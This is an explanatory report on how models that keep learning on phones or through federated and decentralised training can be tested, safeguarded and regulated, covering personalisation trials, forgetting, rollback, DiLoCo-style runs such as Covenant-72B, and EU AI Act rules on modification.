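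A threshold like this allows for random variation. A model that normally refuses 98% of such requests would refuse about 196 of the 200 and would almost never fall below 180. One that refuses only 70% would refuse about 140 and would almost always fail. A client whose model fails could also go back to the shared adapter, even if the server never learns which clients did so.

Clients can add requests from their own work, which nobody else could supply. An automatic judge may make mistakes on these requests, but a hospital or company can have its staff read some of the answers. Individual users are less likely to check answers themselves, and a dishonest client can report that its model passed.

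Oh and Bui call for audits that work under the same privacy limits as the training, and they treat the necessary methods as a subject for research. Ordinary federated evaluation can already count passes and failures. It is harder to design a test that covers what each client's users will ask, especially if the adapter keeps changing after the test.

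## Can a model that keeps learning on the device be tested in advance?

A model that keeps learning on the device can be only partly tested in advance. Engineers can test the model they ship and the procedure that will change it, but not the version a particular person will use in six months, because it doesn't exist yet. Under arrangement B, in which each device adapts its own copy of a shared model, engineers can run the procedure on many sample users and study the results. Safeguards on the device can then catch some of the failures that the sample missed. Arrangement C, in which devices keep learning and pool their updates with no release step, is harder to test because a fault can reach everybody at once.

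### Stored context and changed parameters

An assistant that personalises its answers by looking up a user's old messages still runs on the parameters that engineers tested. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) states that the language models on phones today have identical parameters for every user, and that any personalisation comes from information retrieved for the prompt. This could change, because in the paper's experiments an iPhone 17 Pro trained an adapter for a model with 3 billion parameters, using about 4.1 GB of memory.

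If a stored note causes bad answers, the user can delete it, and the model will behave as it did before. But if the phone has trained the model on the note, deleting the note doesn't undo the change to the parameters.

Personalising a model without changing its parameters doesn't always help, though. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) put up to eight examples of each user's writing in the prompts of small language models. In one test, which involved writing Reddit posts, this gave better results than a shared adapter for only 3% of users. Testers should therefore try a fixed model with many kinds of stored context, but they can do so on the same model that users will run.

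The same researchers developed a method that falls between the two. A second network, trained in advance, takes a user's examples as input and produces an adapter without any training on the phone. It builds each part of the adapter from 16 patterns learned during its own training. Testers can examine this network before release, and it can produce only a limited range of adapters. The researchers warn that it would probably work poorly for people unlike anyone in its training data.

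### Testing the learning procedure

When a phone does train its own model, the main substitute for testing that model is to test the procedure that produces it:

1. Engineers gather data from many people who took no part in training the shared model, or simulate such people.
2. They divide each person's data by time, with older examples for training and newer ones for testing.
3. They score the shared model on the newer examples.
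4. They run the exact training program that the phones will use.
5. They score the personalised model on the same newer examples.
6. They study how the change in score varies between people, and examine the worst cases.

For user $u$, the change is

$$\Delta_u=S(w_u,T_u)-S(w_0,T_u)$$

where $w_0$ is the shared model, $w_u$ is the personalised one, $T_u$ is the user's test data and $S$ is the score. A negative value means that personalisation made the model worse for that user. If the data come from volunteers, engineers can open the ten worst models and look for a common cause. On private phones, they can usually collect only counts of how many users gained or lost.

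Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on people's phones in 2019, using a Google keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters. Each phone trained a personalised version on 80% of its saved text, compared it with the original on the other 20%, and reported the change in accuracy. Users saw no suggestions from the personalised versions. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19%, and 47% of users gained at least 2 percentage points. The paper doesn't report how many of the others lost accuracy.

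The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. With a high rate and few examples per step, many users' models got worse. With more examples per step, a low rate produced a larger average gain than a high one (1.8 points compared with 1.5). The high rate gave more users a gain of over 2 points (39% compared with 29%) but also produced more large losses, a trade-off that the average alone would not show.

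Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) reported in *Motley* how many users ended up worse off. They trained shared models on four public data sets, then let clients that had not taken part in training adapt them.

| Task | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Clients made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten characters | 84.4% | 90.3% | 5.2% |
| Recognising landmarks in photographs | 56.4% | 77.3% | 5.6% |
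| Predicting words in Stack Overflow posts | 26.9% | 28.2% | 14% |
| Predicting words in English and Spanish talks | 16.0% | 16.2% | 40% |

About one client in eighteen ended up with a worse model even when the average gain was 21 points. The 40% in the last row is harder to interpret because personalisation hardly changed the average there, so small random differences could account for many of the gains and losses. Clients with few training examples were more likely to lose accuracy, and their scores were also less reliable if they had few test examples. Wu and colleagues tried letting each client choose its own training settings for the Stack Overflow task, but this worked less well than using the same settings for everyone.

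The 2026 results for language models are also mixed. Augenstein and colleagues made 12 comparisons, measuring word overlap with what the user had actually written. Ordinary training on each user's examples improved the score for 49% to 60% of users, and the generated adapters improved it for 51% to 87%. The researchers don't say how many of the other users' scores fell and how many stayed the same. The choice of measure can also decide whether a procedure passes. In one comparison, generated adapters increased word overlap for 83% of users but raised the probability that the model assigned to the user's actual text for only 5%.

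*Heirloom* (2026) counts personal adapters as worthwhile only if they score at least 3 points higher on average than the vendor's shared adapter and beat it for more than half of the users, with ties counting as no gain. In one case, personal adapters that started from the vendor's scored 6.9 points higher on average and beat it for 17 of 20 users. Because there were only 20 users, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would benefit is wide, from 62% to 97%. Such a rule also tests usefulness rather than safety, since a procedure could pass while making the model worse for almost half of its users.

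### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose engineers run the procedure on 10,000 representative simulated users and find no serious failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The highest failure rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. Among 100 million devices, that would still allow 30,000 failures, though the true number could be zero.

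| Simulated users, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows among 100 million devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |

Training adapters for 10,000 test users is feasible. Geyko and colleagues trained adapters on short histories, with a median of 36 records, in a median time of three minutes per user. At that speed, 100 phones could train adapters for 10,000 users in about five hours. A history of 405 longer records took 1.74 hours, so 10,000 histories of that size would take the same 100 phones about a week. Engineers could also use servers, since adapters trained on server processors improved personalisation as much as those trained on the phone.

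The bound gets weaker in several common situations:

- If only 50 of the 10,000 users speak Welsh, a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate for Welsh speakers is probably below 6%.
- If the engineers made 10,000 users by varying the data of 500 real people, the sample may be worth little more than 500 users. The bound would then be about 6 in 1,000.
- If the test recognises only half of all serious failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.
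- If each simulated user trains once but real phones train every week, the risk can add up. A risk of 3 in 10,000 per update allows up to 1.6% of devices to fail within a year, or 1.6 million out of 100 million.

Engineers can deal with the last problem by simulating a full year of updates for each user, at about 52 times the cost.

### When people and their data change

The bound also depends on future users behaving like the people in the test. Someone who starts a nursing job may begin typing medical terms that their earlier messages didn't contain. A personalised model can be less accurate than the shared one after such a change, because it has adapted to those earlier messages. Wu and colleagues found that longer training on a client's data improved accuracy on similar data but reduced it on examples from other clients.

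*FedAvg for HAR* (2026) indicates the size of this effect in models that recognise physical activities. The shared model was 81% accurate on a general test. After adapting to individual users, the models were more than 80% accurate on those users' own data but only 55% to 70% accurate on the general test. Other people's data are an imperfect substitute for a user's future data, which usually resemble that user's past data more closely.

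A model's own outputs can also change the data it learns from. Suppose someone would naturally write "thanks" half the time and "cheers" the other half. The keyboard always suggests "thanks", and the person accepts it in 20% of the cases where they would otherwise have typed "cheers". The phone will record "thanks" in 60% of cases:

$$0.5+0.2\times0.5=0.6$$

If the phone trains on this record, the model will learn the effect of its own suggestion as if it were the user's preference. The record also makes the model look better than it is, because always predicting "thanks" now scores 60% instead of 50%. Leaving out accepted suggestions would create the opposite error, since the person rejected "thanks" in most of the remaining examples. The phone could sometimes hide its suggestions at random to get a fair sample, but that makes the keyboard less useful.

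Simulations based on old text miss this effect because the text doesn't respond to the model, but there is some evidence that people do. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Those with a personalised model differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. The personalised models drew on past conversations or a questionnaire, so feedback is possible even if the parameters never change. A trial with real users can detect some of these changes, but a five-day trial provides little evidence about what will happen after a year.

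### Forgetting

Training a model on something new can make it worse at things it could already do, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same parameters support many abilities. If this month's training examples are all work emails, the loss measures only errors on work emails, so a training step can make the model worse at arithmetic without increasing the loss.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, measured this in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They trained one adapter on three tasks in turn: classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 training examples. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

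| Model | Bank statements, just after learning them | Bank statements, after science training | Arithmetic, before any training | Arithmetic, after all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 54.7% | 31.0% | 37.1% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 53.3% | 54.0% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 50.7% | 50.6% | 24.3% |

Gemma lost most of its gains on bank statements when it was next trained on science, while the other two models barely changed. In arithmetic, however, most of the fall for Gemma and Llama came during the arithmetic training itself. This may be because the training answers contained only the final number, which could have made the models less likely to work through each problem. Training on a user's short replies could cause a similar problem on a phone.

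A model's size may also affect how well it keeps old skills as it learns new ones. *Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions* (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models on maths and then on computer code. The versions with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the sizes phones usually run, lost much of their maths ability, while the 7-billion-parameter version kept most of it.

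How much a model forgets depends partly on the training method. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that ordinary training causes much less forgetting when engineers choose its settings to preserve old abilities as well as to learn the new task. Paula and colleagues used one set of settings throughout and didn't try to find the best ones, so their figures may overstate how much a carefully designed product would forget.

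*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting to the numbers a model uses to score possible next words, particularly words that rarely appear in the new training text. Adjusting the training method prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Attempts to repair the same numbers after training recovered less than 5% of what was lost. If tests detect forgetting only after a phone has trained its model, the phone may therefore have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

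### Safeguards on the device

Five safeguards can limit the damage if a personalised model goes wrong.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | Storage | Energy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base with an adapter | Removing the adapter restores the tested shared model | A few megabytes for a small adapter | Training still runs the whole base model | The adapter may learn less than full training would |
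| Limit on the size of change | The parameters stay within a set distance of the tested ones | Almost none | Almost none | A tight limit prevents useful learning |
| Fixed test before each update | An accepted version reached the required score on that test | Test examples and earlier scores | One test run for each new version | The phone rejects some good updates |
| Rollback | The phone can return exactly to a saved version | One adapter for each saved version | Almost none | The user loses what the model learned since then |
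| Expiry | No version stays in use after a set date | Almost none | The phone has to train again | Personalisation lapses until it does |

These guarantees hold only if the software works properly, and none of them ensures that the model's answers are good.

A size limit is easiest to understand for a single layer. For an input $x$, an adapter $BA$ changes the layer's result by $BAx$, and

$$\lVert BAx\rVert\le\lVert BA\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$$

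If the phone keeps $\lVert BA\rVert$ below 0.1, the layer's output can change by at most a tenth of the size of the layer's input. But later layers can amplify the change, and even a small change can turn "yes" into "no" if the two answers had almost equal scores.

Engineers can also limit which layers the phone trains. In server experiments, Geyko and colleagues attached adapters to only the last 24 of a model's 36 blocks of layers. This kept 91% of the accuracy gain when they counted every question equally, but only 66% when they counted every user equally. Training was 34% to 45% faster on the phone.

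### How reliable is a test on one phone?

In *Robust Continuous On-Device Personalization for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Sim, Chandorkar and colleagues (2021) simulated a speech recogniser that kept adapting and found that it could eventually drift far from its original behaviour. They therefore recommended that the phone decide after each round of training whether to keep the new version. Wang and colleagues had proposed a similar check for keyboards.

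Testing an update on one phone is difficult because the phone has few test examples. Suppose a new keyboard model is really 2 percentage points less accurate than the old one, and exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of words. With 100 test words, the new model would score higher than the old one about 21% of the time. Requiring the new model to get at least 3 more words right would reduce this to about 8%, but the phone would then also reject more than half of the updates that were really 2 points better. With 2,500 test words, the phone would almost never accept the worse model, even without that requirement.

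The phone needs recent examples to check that the model suits the user, and a fixed set from the vendor to check for forgetting. The vendor's set can include harmful requests, since training can weaken a model's refusals. Energy measurements by Geyko and colleagues suggest that reading 200 questions of 500 tokens each would use roughly 2% of an iPhone's battery, and writing the answers would take more. The vendor should replace some of the questions from time to time, as with repeated tests of a shared model.

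An easier check, which doesn't require correct answers, is to measure how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's. Paula and colleagues did this with KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Llama and Qwen finished with similar values, 3.8 and 3.3, yet Llama's arithmetic accuracy had halved while Qwen's was slightly higher than at the start. A large value is a reason to run a proper test, but there is no established threshold for rejecting an update. The researchers leave automatic rollback based on this measure to future work.

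The test should also cover the rest of the product. *Fast Contextual Adaptation with Neural Associative Memory for On-Device Personalized Speech Recognition* (2021) describes a speech recogniser with a separate component that favours particular words. Repeated personalisation stopped working after the first round because the component's settings suited the original model but not the updated one.

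### Going back to an earlier version

Adapters reduce the storage needed for rollback. Augenstein and colleagues used adapters with 630,000 or 5 million parameters, depending on the setting, for a 1-billion-parameter model. At 4 bytes per parameter, ten saved versions would take up 25 MB or 200 MB. A phone that changed the whole model would need about 500 MB for each saved version, even at 4 bits per parameter.

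Saving the parameters in compressed form can interfere with learning. Suppose the phone stores each parameter to the nearest 0.1, and a round of training moves one from 0.50 to 0.53. The phone saves it as 0.50 again, and the same thing can happen after every later round. Sim and colleagues solved this by adding noise to the compressed parameters before each round, so small changes sometimes survive. The vendor should test the model after compression, because the phone will load that version.

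Rollback can't undo a message that the user has already sent. If a fault developed slowly, it may be hard to tell which saved version is sound. The model may also learn the fault again if the examples that caused it are still in the phone's training data. Old versions can also retain traces of messages that the user has since deleted.

An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed fault can last, but renewing an adapter takes energy. In the iPhone experiments, training on 405 records used 47% of a full charge. With 550 records, the phone started at 85% charge and shut down before it finished. The app also had to stay open with the screen on, which makes frequent retraining impractical for people with long histories. The vendor may need to set an expiry date anyway when it replaces the base model, because existing adapters were tested only with the old one.

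### Why pooling the updates is harder to test

Under arrangement B, a faulty update affects one device, and that device can go back to the tested shared model. Under arrangement C, the shared model keeps changing. If a fault gets into it, every phone that downloads the next version receives the fault and computes its later updates from the faulty model. Rolling back one phone helps only until it downloads the shared model again. The operator has to restore an earlier version everywhere and discard the updates that phones computed from the faulty one.

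The statistical bound is also much weaker. In a simulation of arrangement B, 10,000 users provide 10,000 separate chances for the procedure to fail. In arrangement C, the same users jointly produce one shared model, so for failures of that model they count as a single trial. Suppose the engineers simulate a year of the whole system 20 times, with 10,000 users each time, and the shared model never fails. The upper bound on its failure rate is

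$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx14\%$$

Reaching 3 in 10,000 would take 10,000 simulated years. Feedback also makes realistic simulation harder, because a suggestion that becomes popular on some phones can enter the shared model and influence what people type on all the others.

There is no clear example of a deployed product that works this way. Companies publish too little about their systems to rule one out, and a systematic survey might find one. Google launched its keyboard models in a separate step after federated training. The speech recognisers in the 2021 experiments kept learning, but each adapted to one speaker without pooling updates, so they are closer to arrangement B.

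An operator could turn such a system into a fast version of arrangement A by testing each new shared model automatically and trying it on a few phones before general release. With a new version every night, the operator would have only a few hours to find any serious fault.

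## Could a powerful general-purpose model be trained this way without being tested?

Nobody could realistically train a powerful general-purpose model on phones, but several groups have trained language models on servers in different places, connected over the internet. The largest well-documented one has 72 billion parameters and is much weaker than the leading commercial models. Anyone with a full copy of such a model can test it in the usual ways. The danger is that there may be nobody who is both responsible for testing it and able to prevent its deployment.

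### What a million phones could do

Suppose a million phones each contribute $10^{12}$ useful operations per second for six hours a day, or 21,600 seconds. Their daily total is

$$10^6\times10^{12}\times21{,}600=2.16\times10^{22}$$

A training run of $10^{25}$ operations, a threshold in EU law, would take a million phones about 463 days. Ten million phones would need 46 days, so computing power alone doesn't rule out training a powerful general-purpose model this way.

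The estimate leaves out memory and communication, which would stop the project first. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. A common recipe uses 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with $N$ parameters needs $6\times N\times20N$ operations. For $10^{25}$ operations, $N$ is about 290 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, training takes 4.6 TB of memory, over 1,100 times what Geyko and colleagues used to train an adapter on an iPhone.

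One full update to the model would be 1.16 TB. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, uploading a single update would take 43 hours, or about seven nights at six hours a night. Engineers could instead split the model among more than 1,100 phones, but then every batch of text would have to pass through the whole group and back while phones joined and left.

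A smaller model wouldn't solve the problem. In 2024, Google's researchers considered models of up to 20 million parameters practical for phones. A model of that size would need about 83 quadrillion tokens to use $10^{25}$ operations. That is 5,600 times as much text as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and a model that small would stop improving long before then.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

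The processors in a data centre normally exchange results after every training step. Epoch AI calculated that machines with home internet connections would take about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek V3 if they did the same.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that communicates much less often. Each site has its own group of processors, and a round works like this:

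1. Every site starts with the same global model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps, typically 500, without contacting the others.
3. The sites calculate how far each parameter has moved and average these changes.
4. An outer update applies the average change to the global model, along with some momentum from earlier rounds.

DiLoCo is a variant of federated averaging. Its momentum can move a parameter further than the plain average would if earlier rounds moved that parameter in the same direction. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) stresses another difference, which is that each site keeps its optimiser's running averages from one round to the next. A phone that takes part only once couldn't carry these averages between rounds.

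Most of the runs described here use public text rather than private data and distribute only the machines, so testers can inspect the training data. Hatfaludi and Serban found few attempts to pretrain an entire large model by federated learning, partly because the updates are so large.

In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters. They communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training with the same data and computing power, and the model's perplexity was slightly better (15.02 compared with 15.30). Later results were less favourable. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a central one to perform equally well.

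DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the memory each site needs, because every site trains the whole model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a limit of methods based on federated learning. For a large model, each site therefore has to be a powerful server or a group of them.

### The largest public runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented run and gives figures for two earlier ones. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run by the company Pluralis, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a later one. The last column of the table uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

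| Model and organiser | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers, with 112 H100 processors in total | $6\times10^{22}$ |
| Consilience, Nous Research's Psyche network | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants' machines | $2.9\times10^{23}$ |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants per round, each with at least eight B200 processors | $4.8\times10^{23}$ |
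| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics processors | $2.6\times10^{22}$ |
| Pluralis-13B, Pluralis | 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | Home and rented machines | $4.9\times10^{21}$ |

Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. They compressed the updates heavily. Out of every 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, this saves a factor of

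$$\frac{4096\times32}{64\times(2+12)}\approx146$$

A full update shrinks from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Participants kept a record of the changes they hadn't sent and included most of that amount in later rounds.

Pluralis divided its 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven consecutive parts, and each machine held only one, so people with consumer graphics processors could join. But many small machines can still add up to little computing power. An earlier Pluralis run used more than 1,700 consumer processors to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36.6 billion tokens. Covenant-72B received almost 300 times as much computation from at most 20 participants at a time.

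Scattered machines can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the better ones. Contributors' machines generate the attempts, and a smaller group of servers updates the parameters. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* announced a run of this kind, open to anyone with suitable hardware, for a model with 32 billion parameters. For the model's successor, INTELLECT-3, the company went back to training in one place.

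Some organisations claim to have trained larger models. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained one with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 and promises to publish the weights after training it again. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* also announces training at the hundred-billion-parameter scale. Parameter counts don't show how much training a model received, since a developer can train a huge model for only a few steps. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the Teutonic project planned a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. There is no clear evidence that the run finished, and the model in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, from the same project, has 10 billion parameters.

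Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449* (2026), that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned for 2026. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power used for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4.

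They are also smaller than the largest open run on conventional hardware. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens. Its training will take about $2.5\times10^{24}$ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

### How far this could grow

Epoch AI expects internet training to keep growing quickly but not to catch up with the leading developers this decade. Its estimate draws on three comparisons:

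- The computing power used in these runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of leading models has recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.
- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached $2.43\times10^{18}$ operations per second at its peak. A hundred days at that rate would provide about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, similar to the training of GPT-4.
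- The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same investment in AI hardware would pay for roughly a one-gigawatt data centre, which could train a model with $3\times10^{27}$ operations.

From the last two comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that longer runs could raise the total computation per model 50- to 5,000-fold. It thinks the current growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

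These estimates of what people might contribute aren't evidence that they will. Folding@home's volunteers were supporting medical research, and Bitcoin miners receive a currency they can sell. Contributors to a training network need similar motivation, as well as processors with enough memory, which Bitcoin's specialised machines lack.

The starting point is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, was performing $9\times10^{17}$ useful operations per second. The run's published settings suggest much less. With an average of 16.9 participants, each processing 30 batches of 192 passages with 2,048 tokens per passage, a round covered about 199 million tokens. Since a round took about 1,270 seconds, the rate was

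$$\frac{6\times72\times10^9\times199\times10^6}{1270}\approx6.8\times10^{16}$$

Epoch AI may have counted more machines or assumed that they worked more efficiently. $10^{25}$ operations would take about four months at the higher rate and more than four and a half years at the lower one. The million phones would average $2.5\times10^{17}$ operations per second over a full day, which is more than the lower estimate for the servers, so the servers' advantage lies in their memory and connections.

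### Who could test the model and hold it back

Large companies may also train models across several sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's method for training across distant data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a run across a dozen sites but expects developers to enlarge individual sites first. A company that controls all the sites can freeze, test and withhold the model as usual, but this becomes difficult when the participants are independent.

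| Kind of run | Who has the full model | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| One company with several data centres | The company | The company |
| Independent participants who each train a full copy, as in Covenant-72B | Every participant | Nobody, once participants have copies |
| Independent participants who each hold one part, as in Pluralis-8B | No ordinary participant | Whoever controls enough of the parts or the saved copies |

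These runs normally end with a fixed version, as in arrangement A, so the model doesn't keep changing while it is being tested. But at least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and each needed the full current model to train it. Even if Covenant AI had wanted to keep the model private during testing, any participant could have leaked it.

The project published the model while it was still in training. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* announced that anyone could download the first saved version. Covenant AI later released more versions, including the final one, under an open licence. Outsiders could therefore test the model at several stages, but they couldn't stop its release, and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

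Covenant AI had a chance to test the chat version privately, because it did the final tuning, on 14.8 billion tokens, outside the network. Lidin and colleagues' main results for this version cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. These tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model about as capable as those of 2023 may do limited harm if it fails to refuse them, but a much more capable model would also need tests for dangerous abilities.

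During training, a program called Gauntlet measured whether participants' updates reduced prediction errors on small samples of text, and checked for signs that participants had copied each other's work. These checks help keep out faulty or lazy participants but, like other ways of screening updates, can miss hidden harmful behaviour.

Openness can also give outsiders earlier warning than they would get from a private company. Open Athena is publishing Marin's training logs during the run and has predicted the model's score on a standard benchmark. Someone who wanted to evaluate the model could prepare months in advance, although Open Athena would still decide what to do with the results.

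### Models that nobody can copy

Splitting a model among participants makes it easier to keep private but can make it harder to examine. Pluralis hosts the service that saves copies of its 8.6-billion-parameter model during training, so it could probably have assembled the full model from its parts. A future network might prevent even its operator from doing this.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop participants from collecting the model's parts one at a time. Suppose one participant's part multiplies its input by 6 and the next participant's part multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply the input by 30. The participants agree on a random number, say 2. One multiplies its parameter by 2 and the other divides by 2, giving 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Later they repeat this with 4, giving 48 and 0.625. Someone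 who combines the old 12 with the new 0.625 gets 7.5 instead of 30, so the copy doesn't work.

The real method uses random matrices instead of single numbers:

$$(VT)(T^{-1}U)=VU$$

Here $V$ and $U$ are the parameters on either side of the boundary between two parts, and $T$ is the random matrix. After 10,000 such changes, the perplexity of two small language models had moved by less than 0.01. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train one from scratch.

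The purpose is commercial, since the participants can charge for access and share the income if nobody can take a copy of the model. Testers could still send the model questions through the network, and its behaviour would stay the same even as the stored parameters changed. But they couldn't inspect a complete set of parameters or tune a private copy to look for hidden abilities. One advantage of Long and colleagues' method over publishing the weights is that the participants could withdraw an unsafe model by shutting down enough machines, though they would have to agree to do so and might lose income.

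### Can regulators find the people responsible?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centres appeal to regulators because they are easy to detect and few organisations own them. Epoch AI warns that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the leading developers. If people could train a powerful model on thousands of ordinary machines, a regulator who watched only large data centres would miss it.

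Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes a less alarmed view, and the runs so far support it. Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight B200 processors, far more than an ordinary household owns. They also had to register on a blockchain and upload their updates to Cloudflare's storage service. The registrations don't necessarily reveal people's names, but anyone trying to identify the participants could start with the hardware suppliers and Cloudflare.

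One company can control a training run even when outsiders can join it. At one point during the Pluralis-8B run, the dashboard for Pluralis' *Agora* showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power. A single program run by Pluralis also decided which machines could join. A regulator who wanted the model tested would have had little trouble identifying Pluralis as the company to contact.

It can become less clear who is responsible for a model after it has been trained. Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network it had used, in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant AI's founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of controlling a network that was supposed to have no central authority. If he was right, one more identifiable person could have influenced the project. But a new team then took over the training project, while the original model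 remained available to download. Someone who found a serious fault in that model might have to ask several groups who was responsible for fixing it.

A future group might also train a model without a visible coordinator. Avraham and colleagues say that the software for contributors is enough to train a model, and that Pluralis's central services make coordination easier and safer. The code is public, so others could run it without the company. Training a powerful model would still take a lot of hardware, which makes the owners of large groups of processors easier to find than the software's developers.

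## What do laws require when a model changes after approval?

An approval applies to the assessed version of a product, but a model that keeps learning soon changes. The EU and the United States have similar rules for the products they regulate most strictly, which let a company describe future changes in advance and make them without a new approval if they stay within that description. Most models that learn on phones fall outside these rules because they don't need approval before release.

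### Changes to high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) has to show that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. This process is called conformity assessment. For most of the listed purposes, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

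These duties don't apply yet. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade body Leaseurope reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The National Law Review counts medical devices among those products.

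Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that is already on sale needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The amended Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (text annotated by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

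CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the model periodically on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the retrained model may treat some groups of applicants differently.

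A group of practitioners complains in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) that the definition is vague. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the definition. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission had already published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. A hospital that adapts a shared diagnostic model to its own patients could therefore take on the maker's legal duties, unless the maker had planned for that kind of adaptation. But the hospital might not have to repeat every test. CERRE notes that the EU's general guidance on product rules requires new tests only for the aspects that a change affects.

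### Learning that the provider plans in advance

The Act has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Under Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, a change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes.

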